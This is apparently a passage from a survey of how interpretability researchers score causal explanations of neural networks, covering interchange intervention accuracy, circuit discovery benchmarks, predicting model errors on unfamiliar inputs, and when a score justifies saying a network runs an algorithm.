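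If the network uses one algorithm on 90% of inputs and a second on the other 10%, the first can fully explain its answers on that 90%, but not the whole task. Researchers would still need to describe the second algorithm and find out when the network switches to it.

The failures could also fall on a rare class of inputs that matters more than the rest. Suppose a bank's network sorts customer messages, one in 1,000 of which reports a stolen card, and an algorithm is right about every message except those. The algorithm's IIA is 0.999², or 99.8%, but it explains nothing about how the network handles stolen cards. More random swaps won't help much, because only one pair in a million contains two stolen-card messages. The experimenter has to pick out those messages and score them separately. Published explanations can have similar gaps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 finding by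 uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

### When a network has several methods

Language models sometimes use several methods for what people regard as one task. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models answer questions about a list of people and the foods they love. Earlier research on short lists had found that models use position. If Tim comes fourth and loves tea, a model asked about Tim works out "fourth" and fetches the fourth food. Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered two other methods, in which the model looks up the food that goes with the name "Tim" or uses a pointer that leads straight to the word "tea".

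They designed interchanges for which each method predicts a different answer:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The experimenters copied the activity at the last word of the source into the base. If that activity carries the position "second", the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the swap had no effect.

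In lists of 20, position controlled the answer at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two methods. An algorithm that mixes all three reached 95% agreement with the models' output probabilities. The earlier studies with the clearest evidence for position had used lists of two or three, where nearly every item is first or last, so their results were correct for those lists but did not generalise well to longer ones.

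A good score for a circuit doesn't show that the network has only one method either. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a single circuit on an equal mix of two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full network and 0 is the baseline, the circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found for addition alone also scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks hardly share a method. The mixed circuit combined parts of the separate circuits for each task. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit.

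A circuit that works on some inputs can also fail on others within the same task. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in one model using questions about the first object in a list. It scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. They also tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task, trying each variant's circuit on the other variant. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in seven. They warn that circuit searches average each connection's importance over all examples, so the searches may only partly recover a method that the model uses on few inputs.

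Different circuits can use the same method, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers searched for circuits that perform one copying task, using words that ranged from common to rare. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with common words also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest of five models, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers then ran the same tests on small networks they had trained to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference. Anyone who claims to have found a second algorithm should therefore try each circuit on the other's inputs.

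### Looking for inputs without failures

Early research dealt with imperfect algorithms by looking for a set of inputs on which they were exact. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children aren't holding plants, they aren't holding flowers. The proposed algorithm finds the relation between the two words that differ (flowers are a kind of plant) and reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

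The experimenters ran about seven million swaps, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples, and searched for sets in which every swap worked. They required each set to include both directions of the word relation. In a set with only one direction, no swap should change the answer, so even a part of the network that had no effect on the answer would pass. The largest set they found had 98 examples, or 3.7% of the total, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. Larger sets may exist, because the search didn't try every combination. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach on 1,000 examples from another dataset.

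### Combining several simple algorithms

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider this test too rigid because a single failed swap disqualifies a set. They allow some failures and let different algorithms cover different inputs.

For their first task, they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it did so perfectly. Each candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which holds one of the inputs, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. The candidate with the full sum is trivial because it implies only that the network has the answer, and it scored 100% in every layer.

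Using linear maps, the experimenters found that the three numbers were still separate in the first four layers, and that only the full sum fitted by layer 11. In the layers between, the partial sums had intermediate scores, and X + Y scored highest among them. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. For instance, at a given layer the network may already have added X and Y for some inputs but not for others.

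A *combined* algorithm assigns each input to one of the candidates. It might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. Inputs that no other candidate fits go to the trivial one. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs that go to a non-trivial candidate the *strength* of the explanation, and we can call it coverage.

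To assign inputs to candidates, they tested every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs in both directions and scored it 1, ½ or 0 for two, one or no successful swaps. For each candidate, a program ranked the inputs by how well they scored with all the others, then added them to a group one by one as long as the group's IIA stayed above a chosen threshold. The program assigned the largest group to its candidate and repeated the process with the remaining inputs.

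The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", of which there were 64. One approach works out the part in brackets first. Another uses De Morgan's law to move the outer "not" inside. Each intermediate step of either approach served as a candidate. These are the results for layer 10:

| Required IIA | Coverage of single algorithms | Coverage of combined algorithms |
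|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% or less | 75% for one combination, 88% for another |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

In the addition task, too, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms did when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. A researcher who accepts 80% could therefore apply any of the single algorithms to every input, and would have no reason based on the score to prefer one to another. Only a stricter requirement separates the candidates, but it leaves some inputs without an explanation.

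The coverage figures need some caution because the program counts only swaps within a group. If the 56 inputs that make up the 88% fell into two equal groups, about half of the swaps among them would be between groups and wouldn't count.

Grouping can also remove the difference between two candidates. One candidate's variable is X, and another's is X after applying any "not" in front of it. Half of the 64 inputs have no "not" in front of X. Within that group, the two variables are the same, so both candidates predict the same result for every swap, and we couldn't tell from a perfect score on that group which variable the network uses.

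### Sorting inputs by whether they can be exchanged

*Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a method for finding out what the well-described inputs have in common. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find an alignment map for a variable of the algorithm.
3. Link every two inputs that can be exchanged, meaning that the swap works in both directions. Then search for a large group, or *bucket*, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
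4. Train a classifier, a small model that sorts inputs, to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The search in step 3 starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links. Each run repeatedly adds whichever input leaves the highest share of linked pairs, and stops when that share would fall below 98%. The search returns the largest bucket found across all the runs.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small had learned to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols, each true about half the time. The researchers deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, and found a place in the network that matched it with an IIA of about 78%. They sorted the inputs into two buckets. A and B were never both true in the first bucket and always both true in the second. Swaps mostly worked within each bucket and failed between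 them.

This suggests that the place holds C, which is the same as the final answer whenever A and B aren't both true. If so, a swap fails only when C is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs has both A and B true. C is false half the time. A and B are both true a quarter of the time, so exactly one of the inputs has both true in 2 × ¼ × ¾ = ⅜ of pairs. The IIA should be 1 − ½ × ⅜, or about 81%, which is close to the 78% that the researchers measured.

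They then made "A and B" a separate variable and found a place in the network that matched it almost perfectly. They repeated the procedure at an earlier place, where the match was weaker, and separated A from B. This gave them the whole structure, starting from an algorithm with a single variable. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

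However, a high score inside a bucket can be uninformative. When A and B are both true, the final answer is always "true", so no swap should change it, and a part of the network that does nothing would pass. The same problem affects an experiment on the languages people speak in different cities. The researchers looked for a part of Llama 3.1 8B that holds a city's language and nothing else about the city, but their best map had an IIA of only 14.3%. Sorting produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. However, swapping cities within a bucket shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that had no effect would score 100%. The researchers treat this result as a failure of the map, which doesn't represent language in general.

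### Choosing the inputs after seeing the results

Researchers who choose the inputs after seeing the results can get a perfect score for any hypothesis on some set, by dropping the inputs where it fails. Even if a coin toss had determined whether each pair of the 2,678 sentence examples passed, there would be sets of about 17 examples in which every pair passed.

One safeguard is to calculate how large a set chance would produce. Geiger, Richardson and Potts found that, if coin tosses decided the results, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would be below one in 100 million. Their set has 98. The comparison slightly overstates how unlikely such a set is, because similar sentences probably pass or fail together, which makes large sets more likely. They also found that the 98 examples used only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (words for a narrower category, as "flowers" is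 to "plants"), so the examples are somewhat related in meaning.

Rai and colleagues sorted examples by which connections mattered to each, searched for a circuit in every group, and compared the results with those from random groups. In seven pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. Sorting produced circuits that clearly specialised in different variants for four of these pairs, and less clearly for a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants for two of the seven. For pairs outside these seven, sorting did not consistently reveal more than random grouping.

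A stronger safeguard is to test the boundary on new inputs, which requires researchers to state a membership rule before they run the swaps. The rule can't be "the inputs on which the algorithm works", because nobody can apply that until the results are in. Pîslar and colleagues tested every possible input, so their tasks had no new ones. Their program produces a list assigning each input to a candidate, and such a list can be long. Assigning 64 inputs freely among three options takes up to 101 bits, more than the 64 bits needed for a table of the network's answers. However, the combined algorithm also predicts the results of swaps, which the table doesn't. A short rule such as "X is at most 3" would be much more informative than a list.

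*Bucketing the Good Apples* provides a rule of this kind for the position method. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B lists of ten items, and only 24% of pairs of inputs were exchangeable. The well-described bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three items and the last. A classifier that saw only the item's position learned this rule, and among the new inputs it put in the bucket, the IIA was 90% and 81% of pairs were exchangeable. (If each direction works 90% of the time, independently, both work 81% of the time.) A classifier that used the network's internal features did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs exchangeable. But using that classifier requires running the network and reading off its features, whereas anyone can apply the position rule by looking at the question.

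It also helps to know why a description fails where it does, as we do with friction and v = gt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a similar reason for lists. When they copied in a position near either end, the model strongly favoured the item there. When they copied in one from the middle, the model's preference spread over several neighbouring items, and its wrong answers clustered around the right place. So the position method seems to fail in the middle because the network's record of position is imprecise there. Experimenters can test this separately by measuring how precise the record is in lists of other lengths.

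## Do higher scores track the true algorithm and predict new behaviour?

To test whether a score picks out the right explanation, we need evidence independent of the score. This is hard to get for most networks because nobody knows which algorithm training produced. Researchers have therefore tested their methods on networks deliberately given a known algorithm, and checked whether explanations of ordinary networks predict what those networks do on new kinds of input.

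### Networks with a known algorithm

The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, so we know the network's algorithm for certain. But the network is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and it never stores several pieces of information in the same neurons. A method that works on such a network may not work on a trained one.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) aimed for more realistic networks by training them to follow the compiled programs. They started from the training method that raised the IIA of the small two-neuron network from 81.25% to 100%. That method swaps only the components that the alignment map pairs with a variable of the algorithm, so it doesn't stop the other components from affecting the output.

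For example, suppose that the algorithm outputs 3x + 2, and that the network adds up three components:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

The map pairs the algorithm's only variable with A. B and C cancel on every input, so the network is always right. If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, swapping A gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as the algorithm predicts. The prediction also holds for every other swap of A, so the IIA is 100%. But swapping B alone gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 when the answer should still be 5, so B affects the output even though no variable in the algorithm corresponds to it.

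Gupta and colleagues devised *strict interchange intervention training*, which also swaps the components that the map leaves out. After such a swap, the network should still give the right answer for the base input, and training adjusts the weights to reduce any error. In the example, this would push the network to stop using B and C. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on inputs held back from training. The full collection has 86 networks, including one for a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

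They also trained networks for the same tasks without the extra swaps. These reached an IIA of 100% too, but swapping components outside the intended circuit often changed the answer, whereas such swaps had little effect in the strictly trained networks. This supports the objection from Méloux and colleagues that most versions of approximate abstraction never test the parts of the network that the map leaves out. An IIA of 100% showed that the chosen components played their intended roles, but not that the rest of the network had no effect on the answer.

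We should be a little careful about calling the algorithms of the strictly trained networks "known", because their weights come from training rather than from a compiler. We think they follow the algorithm because they pass interventions, but the benchmark is supposed to help us judge that kind of evidence. The extra test also swaps one component at a time, so it could miss two components that back each other up. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activity with averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they replaced it with zeros, others mattered as well. They say this may mean the circuits aren't entirely true, or may reflect how unreliable zero ablation is. A component that always adds the same constant would produce this pattern.

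### Can search methods find the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues used their networks to compare five methods of searching for circuits. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance. The researchers scored each ranking by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

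One of the methods, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which components it can switch off. An earlier comparison of the two relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and didn't show which was better. On the new networks ACDC was clearly better, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about four times in 10,000.

Part of this gap may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. Several rival methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. One gradient method, which combines estimates from several steps, still did about as well as ACDC. The networks are also very small, and each does only one task, so the ranking of methods could differ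 in a large language model.

These results show that some methods recover a circuit better than others, but not yet whether a faithfulness score would have led anyone to the right circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They measured faithfulness with the formula that subtracts a baseline, for circuits ranging from 0.1% of a network's connections to all of them. They then averaged how far the results were from 1, so a perfect method gets 0. For one extra network, which they had trained to use a known circuit, they reported the AUROC instead.

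These are the results for six of the methods on the indirect-object task:

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance from full faithfulness, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
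| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The order of the methods differs substantially between the two columns, so faithfulness does not closely track the true circuit. Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, but was worse than a random ranking at recovering the known circuit. Two methods both had an AUROC of 0.71 but differed widely in faithfulness.

The columns come from different networks, so this comparison is only suggestive, and Mueller and colleagues don't use it to judge faithfulness scores. Exact patching is slow, so they had to run it on fewer examples, which could explain some of its uneven results. It also measures the effect of each connection separately, and removing several connections together may have a different effect.

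Faithfulness scores also depend on how closely a method's search matches the test. All the faithfulness tests replaced activity with activity from another input. Methods that used the same replacement in their search generally found circuits that scored better than those found by methods that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since such a search resembles the test. A method can therefore score higher on faithfulness without finding more of the true circuit. A fairer experiment would measure faithfulness and recovery on the same network, using many circuits that are wrong to different degrees.

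### When the score is the yardstick

The other half of the benchmark ranks alignment maps by IIA. One hypothesis is that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the base carries a 1 and the source doesn't, so swapping this variable should change the answer from 42 to 32. In their best layers, the best maps reached an IIA of 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2 2B. The scores may be low because the models don't carry a 1, since Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models of this sort add in a quite different way. Or the models may carry a 1 that the maps failed to find. The benchmark has no independent record of the algorithm that would distinguish these possibilities.

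Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on the benchmark. One team entered two methods that use non-linear functions when learning a map. These methods raised the average IIA across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B from 58% to 70% for the country a city belongs to, and from 63% to 72% for the city's language. Arad and colleagues call these gains significant, but say more controls are needed to ensure that the maps isolate variables in the model instead of learning the variables themselves.

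The circuit entries improved as well, and the best of them came within 0.01 or 0.02 of full faithfulness on several models. However, Arad and colleagues give no results for the new circuit methods on the network with the known circuit, so we don't know whether the circuits with better scores are also closer to the true one. The winning method depended on whether the aim was to match the full network or to find the components that help it most.

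### Why an explanation should predict

Researchers can test a prediction on any network, including one whose algorithm nobody knows. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want an explanation to predict new behaviour, beyond giving control of the cases already tested. They add that we often can't say exactly what a task includes. No collection of test questions covers everything people mean by "summarising a text", and researchers easily find inputs on which a network with excellent test results fails.

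Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a reason to expect that algorithms will help. People usually propose short, general algorithms, and a network that has to do well on unfamiliar inputs may learn something similar, because the regularities that make a task easy to describe also make it easier to learn. They cite evidence that some networks first memorise their training examples, then switch to a general method at about the time they start to succeed on new examples.

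This makes it plausible that some networks contain simple algorithms, but doesn't guarantee that any particular network does. The models that answered questions about lists, for instance, mixed three methods. A network may also use the right algorithm on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so Geiger, Harding and Icard require it to represent new inputs with the same variables.

Their condition matters because an algorithm that solves a task predicts the right answer every time. Suppose a model can judge whether a price of 9 dollars lies between 5 and 12 dollars, and we explain this by saying that it compares the price with each limit. The algorithm gives the same answer if the prices are in Turkish lira. If the model then gets the question wrong, we could not have predicted the mistake from the algorithm alone. We would have had to look inside the model and check whether it still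 makes both comparisons.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, turned this check into a method, *counterfactual simulation*. They tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using explanations from earlier research. For the indirect-object task, the key variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. In simplified form, the method works like this:

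1. Give the model a new kind of sentence, for example one with the names of Chinese poets. Suppose it answers with the first name.
2. Copy the activity that stands for the key variable.
3. Put this activity into a familiar sentence that the model gets right, such as one about Ann and Bob, and see whether the model now answers with the first name there too.
4. Repeat this with other familiar sentences. The more often it works, the more likely the original answer is to be right.

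The idea is that if the model reached its answer in the usual way, the copied activity should have its usual effect in other, familiar sentences. Otherwise, the results should be mixed. In this form, the method could miss a consistent mistake, because a clear but wrong record of the position would also have a clear effect in those sentences.

Huang and colleagues compared this with three other methods. *Confidence scores* use the probability the model assigns to its own output. *Correctness probes* are small classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's activity. *Value probing* trains a classifier to read the key variable and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of a mistake.

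The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The AUROC here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. These are some of the results on altered inputs, with the highest of four versions of the confidence score:

| Task | Change to the input | Confidence | Probe at the last word of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
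|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two others? | Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who receives the gift? | Names of Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? | Example cities all in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
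| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Its advantage was much less consistent on ordinary inputs, where a probe at the last word did better on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and confidence did better on exam questions (0.810 against 0.785).

The city task shows why unfamiliar inputs matter. The prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and both confidence and simulation scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model made far more mistakes, and confidence dropped to 0.739 while simulation stayed at 0.931.

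Another comparison gives more direct evidence that causal variables are useful for prediction. On sentences with Chinese names, a correctness probe scored 0.607 on the last word of the prompt and 0.806 on the place that held the key variable. The kind of probe was the same, so the improvement came from where it was applied. But that place wasn't chosen on causal evidence alone, because Huang and colleagues also tuned the layers by how well each one predicted correctness on ordinary inputs.

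### Where the predictions fell short

Value probing read the same causal variables but often did badly. Its AUROC on ordinary city questions was 0.603, compared with more than 0.9 for simulation. The result therefore depended on how the researchers used the variables, as well as on finding the right ones.

Simulation's score also depends on which part of the output is compared. The version that scored 0.856 for a different currency picks out the "yes" or "no" in the model's answer. A version that compares the first words of the output scored 0.624, slightly worse than confidence. Knowing which part to compare is easy for a yes-or-no question but not for an essay.

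The method also needs an explanation to start from. The exam questions cover subjects from law to abstract algebra, but Huang and colleagues could only use an algorithm for picking an option from a list. It describes how the model selects its answer, not how it works out the law or the algebra, which helps explain why simulation had little advantage there. They also used linear maps, which could miss variables that a model stores in another way. Each prediction takes many runs of the model, which is one reason they didn't try simulation on a model with 70 billion parameters.

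The method also estimates only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model will give. These experiments suggest that a good explanation can help predict how a model handles unfamiliar wording, names and formats. They don't test whether it predicts behaviour on a different task, because the inputs were deliberately changed in ways that kept the underlying task the same.

### Does a higher score mean better predictions?

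Even if explanations with high scores predict well, a higher score may not mean a better prediction. All explanations above a certain score might predict equally well, or differences in their accuracy might depend on something the score doesn't measure.

Huang and colleagues compared IIA with AUROC for different placements of the variables. On ordinary inputs, placements with a higher IIA generally had a higher AUROC, meaning they predicted correctness better. But once IIA came close to 1, further increases brought no improvement. IIA would therefore be little help in choosing between two very good placements.

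Some placements in early layers had a high IIA but were weak predictors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. Suppose the model records the right position in all 100 new sentences, but a later step goes wrong in 50 of them. Swapping the early record controls the answer whenever the later step works, so the record's IIA can be high on familiar sentences. But because the record is right in all 100 new sentences, it doesn't help predict which ones the model will get wrong, and its AUROC is 0.5.

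The explanation may still be right that the variable is at the early placement, but it leaves out the step that fails. Huang and colleagues recommend using prediction as an additional test and, when two placements have a similar IIA, preferring the one that predicts correctness better. That advice only makes sense if IIA doesn't already contain this information.

The comparison also held the algorithm fixed and varied where its variables were placed in the network, so it can help us choose between placements of one algorithm but not between different algorithms. If one algorithm scores 90% and another scores 95%, these results give us no direct reason to expect better predictions from the second.

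### Editing and further training

Geiger, Harding and Icard also want explanations to predict what a network will do after more training, but there is little evidence on whether they can. Huang and colleagues changed the inputs but not the weights, and the benchmarks compare explanations of unchanged networks. None of these experiments shows whether the highest-scoring of several explanations of one network is the best guide to changing it.

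To test this, researchers could take several explanations with different scores and use each to plan the same edit, such as making a model treat two particular objects as equal. They could then compare how often each explanation's edit works on new inputs and how much it changes the model's other behaviour. These side effects matter because an edit can succeed without a correct explanation, as swapping u did in the made-up three-neuron network.

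Further training would be a harder test, since the experimenter doesn't choose which weights change. An explanation would have to predict, for instance, that training on a new currency will change only how the model reads the numbers and leave the two price comparisons intact. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability research to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. If researchers recorded such predictions before training, the results could count against an explanation, even one with a high score.

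## When does a score justify saying that the network runs the algorithm?

People usually use faithfulness scores to support unqualified claims, such as "the network compares each pair and then compares the results." A researcher whose algorithm agrees with a network in 93% of swaps has to decide whether that is enough to justify such a claim.

### Three views of the cut-off

On one view, "explains" is a matter of degree, like "tall", and needs no cut-off. We can say that one person is taller than another without deciding how tall a tall person has to be. Likewise, an algorithm with a score of 95% would explain a network better than one with 85%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that a higher score makes us more justified in reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network.

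This view avoids treating 89.9% and 90.1% as different in kind. But a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to release a model or keep testing it, still needs a cut-off. And even if an algorithm can explain a network to a greater or lesser degree, the score may not measure that degree. In the earlier example with the variables U and V, the IIA over single swaps was 100%, even though the algorithm was wrong about which variable depended on which.

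Another view is that there is a cut-off, but it depends on the purpose. A road can be flat enough for cycling but not flat enough to keep a marble from rolling. Jacovi and Goldberg thought of faithfulness this way, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let whoever uses the score choose the cut-off.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, raise a problem for using a simplified model's purpose to choose a measure of error. If we know what task the model is for, we can test it on that task directly and needn't ask how closely it resembles a more detailed model. If we don't know the task, we can't use it to choose the measure. The same problem applies to choosing a cut-off. I don't think it rules out relying on purpose, because people often know which mistakes would be serious before they can test for them. A hospital knows that missing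 a dangerous drug interaction is worse than a false alarm, though it can't test a network on next year's patients.

On the strictest view, we can say that a network runs an algorithm only if the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. A single mismatch then shows that the network runs something else, so anyone with a score below 100% should call the algorithm an approximation and report the score. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as the strict reading when they discuss the network with one exception.

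People don apply the strict view to ordinary computers. An eight-digit pocket calculator can't add 1 to 99,999,999, but we still say that it adds. We say this confidently because we know where the calculator fails, and we can't learn where a network departs from an algorithm from a score alone.

### A parallel from the theory of belief

Philosophers have a similar problem about belief, because confidence comes in degrees but we also say simply that somebody believes something. According to the *Lockean thesis*, it is rational to believe a statement if and only if it is rational to have a confidence in it above some threshold short of certainty. *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, describes the thesis as seemingly innocuous but in conflict with two equally plausible principles. One is that if it is rational to believe each of two statements, it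 is rational to believe both together. The other is that it is not rational to believe a contradiction.

The *lottery paradox* shows the conflict. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and our threshold for belief is 99%. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so we believe that it will lose. If we combine these beliefs, we believe that every ticket will lose, but we also know that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the same contradiction arises with a larger lottery.

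The *preface paradox*, from Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), involves no random draw. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but also believes, from experience, that the book contains a mistake. If there are 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 5%. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio, in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs* (2021), note that philosophers usually take this paradox to refute the Lockean thesis, but that the refutation assumes rational people believe the conjunction of everything they believe. Someone who drops that assumption can keep the threshold for belief, but can no longer combine beliefs freely.

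The network that treats 3 followed by 8 as an equal pair raises the same problem. Suppose a tester knows that the algorithm is wrong about exactly one of the 100 possible second pairs, but not which one. The tester can then be 99% confident, for any given pair, that the algorithm is right. If 95% confidence is enough to assert something, the tester may assert of each pair that the algorithm is right about it, while knowing that one of those 100 statements is false.

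This is only a parallel, because a faithfulness score isn't a degree of confidence. Once a tester has seen a genuine mismatch, the chance that exact abstraction holds is zero, even if the score is 99%. An algorithm that passes three tests out of three scores 100%, but so few tests give little reason for confidence. A cut-off on the score sets how closely the algorithm and the network have to agree. We need a separate standard for how sure we have to be that they agree that closely.

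### Ten steps at 95%

Combining claims causes trouble in practice because an explanation of a complicated behaviour usually has several steps. Suppose an algorithm has ten steps, and each is right about the network on 95% of inputs. The share of inputs on which all ten are right depends on how the failures overlap:

| Where the steps fail | Inputs with all ten steps right |
|---|---|
| All on the same 5% of inputs | 95% |
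| Independently of one another | 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% |
| Each on its own separate 5% | 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50% |

Suppose an explanation has ten steps and each is right 95% of the time. If we don't know how much their errors overlap, we can only guarantee that the whole explanation is right 50% of the time. With 20 such steps, we can't guarantee that it is ever right. To guarantee 95% for the whole ten-step explanation, each step would have to be right 99.5% of the time.

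With a cut-off of 90%, ten papers could each correctly report that one step passes, while the combined account is wrong about at least one step on half of all inputs. A wrong step needn't produce a wrong answer, because the mistake may not affect later steps. Researchers have to test the steps together to find out how often the final answer is wrong.

### Testing the whole chain

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn this into a set of requirements, which they call axioms. They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps, one after another. They also need two translations. One turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, as an alignment map does, and the other turns the algorithm's values back into activations. This allows four kinds of test:

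| | One step alone | Every step so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare internal values** | Give the algorithm's step the network's own earlier values. Does it produce the network's next value? | Run the algorithm from the input. Does it reach the network's value at this point? |
| **Compare final answers** | Replace this step of the network with the algorithm's. Does the network's answer stay the same? | Replace every step up to this point. Does the answer stay the same? |

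An algorithm passes with error ε if each test fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues prove that if each one-step comparison of internal values has an error of at most ε, the agreement after i steps is at least 1 − iε. If the failures are independent, the agreement is at least (1 − ε)ⁱ. These bounds give the 50% and 60% in the ten-step example. For the tests that replace parts of the network, they could prove such a guarantee only by assuming that every part of the network is reversible and that the two translations exactly undo each other.

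They tried the tests on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses joined by "and", and each clause has two items joined by "or", such as "x₁ or not x₂". There are five variables, so there are 32 ways to make each one true or false. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the proposed algorithm, it works in three steps:

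1. It splits the text into ten clauses.
2. It checks the formula against the 32 possibilities, using 34 neurons that each respond to particular ones.
3. It answers yes if any of these neurons is active.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of the second step. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula is true under any of a short list of possibilities. The detailed version also allows conditions such as "true under this possibility but not under that one".

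| Agreement with the network | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 neurons | 69% | 82% |
| Final answer | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The simple version looks better if you compare only final answers, but it describes the neurons much less accurately. With a 95% cut-off, both versions pass when scored on final answers and fail when scored on neurons.

The figures for the neurons are also less damning than they look, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. If the neurons' errors were independent and equally common, the detailed version would be right about each neuron 99.4% of the time, and the simple one 98.9%. It could therefore be fair to say both that the detailed version describes each neuron correctly about 99% of the time and that it gets at least one neuron wrong on nearly a fifth of formulas. The same thing happens with the claims in a book in the preface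 paradox.

Comparing internal values can't replace tests that alter the network. The algorithm's clauses in the first step matched the network's on every test formula. But when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the network's first step with the algorithm's, about 4% of the answers changed, because the substitute activations left out other information that the network uses. In the third step, they counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but had to set active neurons to 2 when translating back into activations. Without this adjustment, the answer changed on about 25% of formulas with the detailed version and 13% with the simple one. The network adds up the neurons' activity, so it may need several moderately active neurons to answer yes, whereas the algorithm needs only one.

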